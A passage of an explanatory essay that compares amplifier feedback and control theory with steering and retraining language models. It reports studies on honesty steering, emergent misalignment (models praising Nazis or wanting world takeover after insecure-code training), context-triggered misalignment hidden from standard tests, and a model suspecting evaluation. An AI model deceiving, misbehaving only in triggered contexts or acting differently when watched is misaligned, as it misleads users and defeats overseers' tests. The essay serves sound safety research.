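As the strength increases, a word weakly associated with the concept becomes more likely and then less likely. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that most words follow this pattern, and check their predictions on eleven language models. At moderate strength, the model favours the concept but can still produce a variety of words. At high strength, it produces the few most strongly associated words almost regardless of the prompt.

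The steering strength at which a word's probability peaks depends on the text before it, so a strength that suits one prompt can be too weak or too strong for another. This is a reason to measure the model's current state before deciding how much to steer.

### Steering only when the activations call for it

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, make such a measurement for every token. They gave Llama-3.3-70B a role in which it had already made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and told it either to admit the mistake or to deflect questions about it. They used 50 such scenarios to train a simple classifier to separate honest from dishonest answers by their activations. The classifier supplies a direction for honesty and a threshold along it. The method moves a token's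 activation towards honesty only if it falls below the threshold.

Two methods were tried for moving tokens that fall below the threshold. The target method moves them all to the same point, which at the chosen setting was 36 standard deviations beyond the average for honest answers. The mirror method moves each token by a multiple of its distance below the threshold, which was eight at the chosen setting. A token just below the threshold therefore gets a small push from the mirror method and a very large one from the target method.

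The model then received instructions to be dishonest in 112 new scenarios, and an AI judge scored its honesty out of 100. With honest instructions and no steering, the model scored 93. The model also answered ordinary MMLU questions with the steering on, to measure side effects.

| Steering | Honesty under dishonest instructions | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 82.2% |
| Same vector for every token | 75 | about 69% |
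| Target method | 77 | 65.8% |
| Mirror method | 62 | 78.9% |

The target method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points because this model's activations on neutral text, such as exam questions, are near or below the honesty threshold. The method therefore treated harmless tokens as dishonest and shifted their activations a long way. The mirror method lowered the score by only 3 points, but it also restored less honesty. When the methods used a direction for compassion instead, the target method lowered the score by 4 points and the mirror method barely lowered it. Herbster and colleagues also found that the target method preserved the abilities of a second model, Qwen3.6-27B, when steering it towards honesty. The loss therefore depends on how well the measurement separates bad text from neutral text in a particular model.

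Most of the improvement in honesty depended on steering the prompt, not on correcting the answer as the model wrote it. When Herbster and colleagues steered only the answer tokens, both methods scored just 42. Steering the prompt probably weakened the dishonest instructions before the model began to answer.

The method can correct faults that appear after it is designed, as Black's feedback did when tubes aged. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice, which lowered its score on MASK, a test of honesty, from 56.3 to 46.2 per cent. Steering with the vector from the original model raised the score to 79.4 per cent with the target method and 74.6 per cent with the mirror method. Steering was less effective against the wider misbehaviour that the fine-tuning had caused. It reduced the rate of misaligned answers, which had risen from zero to 40.7 per cent, to 24.2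 per cent with the target method and 20.8 per cent with the mirror method.

Herbster and colleagues also steered the impostors in *Among Us*, a game where impostors win by lying to the other players, the crewmates. The crewmates' win rate rose from 49 per cent to 95 per cent with the target method and 80 per cent with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues attribute the rise to the impostors' honesty rather than weaker play, arguing that neither method measurably reduces capability. Their MMLU results contradict that argument for the target method, so the mirror method's result is better evidence that honesty caused the rise.

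This kind of steering forms a loop of sorts, because correcting one token affects the activations of later tokens, which the method then measures. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) adds a controller that also accounts for accumulated error from earlier tokens, and proves that the controller is stable over a range of settings if activations respond linearly to steering. But the measured activations are only a proxy for honesty, so the method does not correct a lie that doesn't show up along the chosen direction.

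Robots can come closer to Black's arrangement, because instruments can measure what they do. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) steers models that turn images and instructions into movements. To make a robot move higher, it sets a target of twice the starting height, measures the difference from the target at each step, and adjusts selected neurons accordingly. An earlier method held those neurons at a constant value, which often made the robot worse at its task because it did not adapt as the situation changed. Language models have no comparable measurement or numerical target for honesty or helpfulness.

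### Side effects of steering

Steering avoids retraining, but it can still damage other abilities. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes the broadest comparison of these side effects, using an evaluation suite called SteerScope. The study tested 23 methods, including ordinary prompts and fine-tuning as well as activation steering, on two Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the model bring a given concept into its answers, and an AI judge scored the result from 0 to 2. Yang and colleagues also averaged eleven measures of side effects, including knowledge, mathematics, fluency, social bias and needless refusals.

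Stronger steering generally expressed the concept more clearly and caused more side effects. A-PSR, one of the most effective methods, learns how strongly to steer each token, but it still had this trade-off. On the larger model, it raised the concept score by 1.30 points and worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12, with each measure normalised by its range.

No steering method, on either model, expressed the concepts more strongly than a carefully written prompt without causing more side effects. To check whether this depended on weighting every side effect equally, Yang and colleagues tried a million random sets of weights from each of three distributions. The prompt remained unbeaten in more than 99.8 per cent of cases when the weights were drawn uniformly or were nearly equal, and in about 90 per cent when a few measures dominated.

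These tests involve adding a topic to an answer, which may be easier to do with a prompt than suppressing a fault. A prompt is also a weak defence when somebody else writes the instructions, as in the dishonesty experiments. Another advantage of steering is that its strength can be adjusted.

A preset correction can do more harm when conditions differ from those the developer calibrated it for. Yang and colleagues built their corrections from English examples and tried them on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the smaller model, most methods still expressed the concept about as well as in English. But for 11 of the 13 methods compared, which included prompts and fine-tuning, the answers were less relevant to the question than in English. Fluency also fell more for 9 of the 13.

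The direction of steering matters as well as its strength. Some weak steering vectors slightly improved the smaller model's MMLU score. When Yang and colleagues reversed those vectors, the gains disappeared or became losses, so not just any small disturbance would have produced them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model's representation of the added concept overlaps with the abilities MMLU tests.

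Reversing the feedback in an amplifier has a more predictable result. In the 1977 interview, Black said that positive feedback makes distortion worse, decibel for decibel. There is no comparable rule for a steering vector's side effects, which depend on the concept, the model and the ability the developer tests.

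## Where the linear assumptions fail

A linear system responds twice as strongly to twice the input, and its response to two inputs together is the sum of its responses to each. Black's amplifier was never perfectly linear, because a perfectly linear amplifier adds no distortion, but it only had to be nearly linear. Black called the tube amplifiers of the time "remarkably linear" and derived his formulas for steady gain by assuming small variations. He also needed a small increase in the tubes' drive to always produce a large increase in their output.

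### Saturation

Suppose the amplifier in the worked example, with a gain of 10,000 and a feedback fraction of 0.01, cannot put out more than 10 volts. An input of 0.1 volts gives 9.9 volts, as Black's equation predicts. An input of 0.2 volts should give 19.8 volts but gives only 10. The feedback network returns a hundredth of that, which leaves a difference of 0.1 volts to drive the tubes. This is about a hundred times the difference in the first case, but the output is already at its limit, so feedback cannot correct the error.

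The quantity that matters is the local gain, the extra output from a small extra input. Black's equation still holds for small changes if A stands for the local gain:

| Local gain of the tubes | Loop gain, L | Local gain with feedback | Share of added distortion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 99.0 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 90.9 | 9% |
| 100 | 1 | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 9.1 | 91% |
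| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The tubes can lose nine-tenths of their local gain before the overall gain drops by a tenth. Feedback therefore hides approaching saturation until shortly before it happens. Black measured this in a three-stage amplifier, whose gain with feedback hardly changed with input size until almost the overload point.

Parts of a neural network can saturate too. Rodríguez Abella and colleagues note that older networks used activation functions that flatten out for large inputs, which weakens the gradients used in training. The slope of the logistic function, for example, falls from 0.25 at an input of 0 to about 0.00005 at an input of 10. Modern networks mostly use functions that do not flatten out for large positive inputs. But a whole policy can still stop responding to correction, even when the overseer correctly scores every output as bad.

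### Groups that teach nothing

In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method for language models, the model answers the same prompt several times. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and those with below-average scores less likely. If every answer has the same score, all the differences are zero and the scores don't affect the weights.

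Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how often this occurs when each answer is simply right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p and the group contains G answers, the chance that all the answers agree is

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a policy's success rate is 1 in 1,000 and each group has eight answers, 99.2 per cent of groups contain no success, and the policy learns nothing from them. A group would need 693 answers to have an even chance of containing a success.

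The formula also applies to unwanted behaviour, with p as the rate of deviation. With eight answers per group, 43 per cent of groups give no signal when the policy deviates 10 per cent of the time. That share rises to 92 per cent at a deviation rate of 1 per cent, and to 99.2 per cent at 0.1 per cent. Correction therefore weakens as the deviation becomes rarer. An amplifier's loop gain, by contrast, does not depend on how much distortion is left, so feedback reduces faint distortion by the same factor as loud distortion.

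Bay and Yearick estimated how common silent groups might be in practice using 215,608 mathematics problems, each of which Llama-3.1-8B had attempted 64 times. At the usual group size of eight, 44 per cent of groups would give no signal, compared with 17 per cent at a group size of 64. They call 11.2 per cent of the problems silent at any group size, because the model got all 64 attempts right or all 64 wrong. That figure is probably too high, since a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 94 per cent chance of failing all 64.

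Safety training may have failed in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) because the answers within each group received equal scores. GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts, and the researchers then enlarged the set to 1,000. They point out that a harmful request can produce eight good refusals, all with full marks, and that eight unsafe answers with equal scores would be just as uninformative. In either case, only the KL penalty still acts. They did not record how many groups had equal scores, so this remains their best explanation but has not been confirmed by measurement.

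*EP-GRPO* (2026) reviews several remedies. Some methods replace silent groups with new ones, some skip prompts that they predict will produce silent groups, and others derive a signal from the model's uncertainty about each word. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, replacing silent groups was the fastest way to improve on the hardest problems but required 3.5 times as many samples. Resampling cannot help with a prompt that the model never answers well, but fine-tuning on examples can, because the developer supplies the good answer.

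### Deviations too rare to find

Black's feedback network picked up even a faint stray tone, but a developer who tests a sample of outputs can miss a rare deviation.

If a policy deviates once in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10 per cent chance of containing a deviation. A sample of about 30,000 raises that chance to 95 per cent. A service that answers ten million requests a day would produce about a thousand deviations daily.

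If a developer checks 1,000 outputs and finds no deviations, they can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, only deviation rates above 0.3 per cent, which is 30 times the true rate of 1 in 10,000 in this example. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that corrective training had halved the true rate, they would need to check nearly half a million outputs from each version of the policy.

These figures are reliable only if the test prompts resemble the prompts people send. If the deviations cluster in situations the tests do not cover, running more of the same tests will not reveal them.

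### Narrow training with broad effects

An engineer who knows how a linear circuit responds to each of two signals can add those responses to predict its response to both together. If training worked this way, developers could test each correction separately and then combine them. The best-known evidence that they cannot is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour produces bad behaviour on unrelated subjects.

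Jan Betley and colleagues reported the effect in 2025 after fine-tuning GPT-4o on examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws without warning the user. The resulting model sometimes praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice or said it wanted to take over the world, although none of this was in the training data. A version trained on secure code did none of these things. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) note in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the headline rate of 20 per cent came from eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected after seeing interesting answers. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6 per cent.

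Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and twelve open models. They trained one copy of each model on insecure code and another on secure code, then had both copies complete 240 neutral sentences three times each. One sentence began with someone betraying a person's trust. A DeepSeek model trained on secure code continued with "end the friendship", while the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the betrayer with a gun. An AI judge scored each completion for alignment from 0 to 10.

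GPT-4o showed the effect again. Among the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B showed it in both training runs. The insecure copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 3.1 and 4.4 points lower than the secure ones, and those of Qwen3-235B scored 1.0 and 1.2 points lower. Three more models showed the effect in only one run. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found lower alignment after insecure-code training in all four models it tested, but both of its open models had more than 200 billion parameters, as did the two open models that showed the effect consistently in Schreiber and Goldstein's study.

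Emergent misalignment depends on the training data as well as the model's size. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed no emergent misalignment after training on insecure code but a rate of about 42 per cent after training on bad medical advice. Herbster and colleagues produced a similar rate in a 70-billion-parameter model with risky financial advice.

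Nobody has settled why the effect spreads so far. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that researchers have supported the competing explanations with different models and data, which makes them hard to test against each other. One clue, from *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), is that fine-tuning shifted the model's internal activity in partly overlapping directions for the training prompts and for unrelated test questions.

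In Perrier's linear model, correcting one behaviour also changes any other that depends on the same weights, so broad effects alone are not evidence of nonlinearity. But in that model, the two behaviours change in a fixed proportion as training moves the weights in one direction.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, alignment loss did not grow in proportion to task learning. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93 per cent of the coding task by step 8 of 40, with no statistically significant loss of alignment. Nearly all the damage came while it was learning the last 7 per cent. Across the seven runs that showed the effect, stopping at the last safe point kept an average of 93 per cent of the task performance.

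Schreiber and Goldstein's conclusion that developers can avoid emergent misalignment with proper training is too strong. A loss too small to detect may still exist, and the result depends on the test. Under adversarial prompts, the Qwen3-235B model whose training they had stopped early behaved much like the fully trained one.

### Why good data do not cancel bad data

Mixing experiments test more directly whether training signals add. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. If the good examples only diluted the bad ones, misalignment should have increased steadily with the share of insecure code.

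On the usual questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4 per cent of the time, even when 90 per cent of the examples were insecure code. When the prompt resembled the coding tasks, the rate was 22.3 per cent with 20 per cent of the data insecure and 25.0 per cent with 90 per cent insecure, so more than quadrupling the share of insecure code added less than three percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the rate rose from 31.2 to 43.3 per cent.

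These averages do not show that, on some individual questions, adding more insecure code made GPT-4o less misaligned over part of the range. To check this, Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three proportions of insecure code, and the confidence intervals for misalignment at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

Later training on good data did not cancel the earlier training. After training on up to 10,000 ordinary helpful examples, models could pass the usual tests and still misbehave when the prompt resembled a coding task. In an amplifier, by contrast, an equal and opposite signal removes the distortion wherever it came from.

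Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. When a fifth of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, including one from a user who was bored on a road trip. When the user was instead bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes had apparently taught the model to limit its misaligned answers to contexts related to fish, so more testing with the road-trip question would not have revealed the problem.

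### Where changes do combine

Some training is much closer to linear. In *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tracked models during reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In their main experiment, a straight line accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation over time in most individual weights, and it fitted the logarithms of the models' word probabilities about equally well. In fine-tuning on examples, the typical figure for the weights was only about 40 per cent. The linear pattern held in 13 settings, with models from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training* (2026) reports an even better fit for the main direction in which the weights move, above 98 per cent in most weight matrices.

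Wang and colleagues used this to skip some of the training. They drew a line from the weights at the start through the weights at step 300 and extended it. Accuracy on a mathematics test improved up to the equivalent of about step 900, then fell. They attribute the fall to small errors in the estimated direction, which grow with distance.

A straight path shows that more of the same training has a predictable effect, but not that the effects of different kinds of training add together, which linearity also requires. To test this, researchers subtract a model's original weights from its fine-tuned weights to get a task vector, then add the task vectors from several kinds of training to one model.

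If τ₁ and τ₂ are two such changes, their combined effect on a behaviour score is approximately

g·τ₁ + g·τ₂ + ½τ₁ᵀHτ₁ + ½τ₂ᵀHτ₂ + τ₁ᵀHτ₂

where g is the gradient of the score and H describes its curvature. The last term contains both changes, so testing each one alone cannot reveal it. Suppose each correction alone removes 10 points of deviation, and this term puts 4 back. Together they remove 16 points instead of 20. If the developer halves both corrections, each removes about 5 points and the last term shrinks to 1, so together they remove 9 out of 10. Small changes therefore add better than large ones.

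*Model Merging* (2026) attributes much of the interference between task vectors to this curvature. Researchers trained a linear approximation of an image model so that there was no curvature in the weights. This improved accuracy by up to 5 points when they added several tasks, and the improvement was up to 13 points when they subtracted one. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) also says that simply adding task vectors often makes them conflict.

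Steering vectors have similar limits. *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) reports that adding two vectors can change the language of a model's answers and shorten them at the same time. This worked in four models, provided that each vector was added at the right strength and layer. It was most reliable when the vectors were nearly perpendicular.

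Many pairs of style vectors are not orthogonal. In the examples in *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for concise and expert writing have a cosine of −0.45, and those for casual and empathetic writing have a cosine of 0.46. If the vectors in each pair have equal length, adding the expert vector reduces the push along the concise vector to 55 per cent of its original size, and adding the empathetic vector raises the push along the casual vector to 146 per cent.

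Overlap between steering vectors is only part of the problem. In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) steered two models towards pairs of writing styles, such as formal language and rhetorical questions. Each style was 16 to 40 points weaker on a 100-point scale than when steered alone, depending on the model and the method. Even with a method that removed the overlap between vectors entering at the same layer, the styles weakened by 16 points in one model and 29 in the other. When four styles were combined, they barely appeared or were absent under most methods.

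Even a single steering vector may not have a constant gain. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) examines a common way of comparing how steering affects a model in conversation and as an agent, in which researchers measure both effects at one steering strength and treat the ratio as a property of the model. This is valid only if the two effects stay proportional at every strength, which the earlier work had not checked.

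### Training changes the thing it corrects

A training step changes the policy, so a measurement made before the step may be wrong after it. Control engineers face a related problem in adaptive control, where a controller changes its own settings while it runs.

*Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues, 1985) describes a classic failure. The controller adjusted two gains, one on the command and one on the measured output, to make a machine respond in a chosen way. The standard stability proof assumed that the machine had a single lag, but the simulated machine also had some faster dynamics, which a designer might reasonably have ignored.

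The command was a constant 2, and the measurement contained a small, steady ripple. At first the output settled near 2. Much later it began to oscillate and then grew without limit, although neither the command nor the ripple had changed.

The cause was a slow drift in the gains. Many pairs of gains can hold the output at 2, so the error did not determine which pair the controller should use. To adjust the feedback gain, the controller multiplied the error by the measured output. The ripple was present in both, and its square is positive on average, so the feedback gain kept rising. Any feedback gain would have been safe with a single lag, but with the faster dynamics the loop becomes unstable once the gain passes about 17.

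The example shows that a system can track its target well while already making the adjustments that will destabilise it. A policy might similarly drift in ways that its score does not measure, although the mathematics differs. Two standard remedies have rough equivalents in training. Engineers can stop adjusting the gains when the error is no larger than the expected noise, much as Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training once the model had learned its task. They can also add a leak that steadily pulls the gains back towards chosen values, as the KL penalty pulls a policy towards the reference policy.

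Black could also rely on a tube to amplify a test tone the same way it amplified a telephone call. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a recent frontier model often considered that it might be in an evaluation, which makes its behaviour in tests less reliable evidence of how it behaves in use.

### What survives without linearity

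Some of Black's results need only limits on the local gain. If the local gain of the tubes stays between 1,000 and 10,000, however it varies with the signal, the local gain with feedback stays between 90.9 and 99.0. The overall gain also still depends mainly on the feedback network, as long as the tubes can deliver the output with only a small difference at their input.

The small-gain theorem, which George Zames published in 1966, gives a more general guarantee of stability. It applies to two systems in a feedback loop, even if they are nonlinear and change over time. A system's gain here is the largest ratio of output size to input size over all inputs. If the product of the two gains is below one, a bounded disturbance can cause only a bounded response.

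The reasoning takes one line. Let γ be the product of the gains, u the size of the disturbance and e the size of the signal it causes in the loop. That signal cannot be larger than the disturbance plus whatever comes back after one trip:

e ≤ u + γe, so e ≤ u/(1 − γ)

When γ is 0.5, the signal can be at most twice the size of the disturbance. Delaying a signal doesn't change its size, so this limit holds for any delay.

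This generality makes the theorem too strict to show that Black's amplifier in the worked example is stable, even though it is. The theorem requires a loop gain below one, and the amplifier's loop gain is 100. Patent examiners had held essentially the same rule against Black. In a linear amplifier with a loop gain below one, negative feedback cannot even halve the distortion. Nyquist could prove that much stronger feedback was safe because he also used the timing of the returning wave, but his method requires a linear circuit.

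Engineers already apply the theorem to neural networks that control machines. To do so, they need a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how much the network's output can change for a given change in its input. *React to Surprises* (2025) explains that a small constant rules out large responses to small changes. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026) uses such a limit to test whether a loop containing a network is stable, with a calculation that does not grow with the network's depth. In the controller that *Neural-ESO* (2026) describes, a network with a smaller constant needs less stabilising from the rest of the system.

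The limit only has to hold for signals that can occur in the system. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) calculates the constant for a restricted range of signals, then proves that the signals never leave that range. Similarly, an engineer can rely on Black's equation for an amplifier that never has to deliver more than 10 volts.

To apply the theorem to training a language model, a developer would first need a way to measure the size of a deviation across everything the model might do. The developer would also need firm limits, not just averages, on how much any correction could change that deviation and how strongly the overseer and the training program could respond to it. The poisonous recipes show how hard such limits would be to establish, because changing a road trip to a fishing trip was enough to turn a model with no detected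 misalignment into one that often misbehaved.

Repeated correction raises a further difficulty. If each round adds to the corrections before it, a constant error makes the total correction grow without limit, so the gain is infinite and the theorem does not apply. A leak solves this. Let w be the total correction and e the remaining deviation, and suppose each round removes a fraction ρ of w and adds k times e:

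w(t+1) = (1 − ρ)w(t) + k·e(t)

The gain of this part of the loop is k/ρ. If each unit of correction removes g units of deviation, the theorem guarantees stability when gk/ρ is below one. But a constant deviation then settles at 1/(1 + gk/ρ) of its original size, so more than half of it remains. To remove more and still guarantee stability, a developer would have to know more about the policy than the size of its response, as Nyquist knew the timing of the returning wave.
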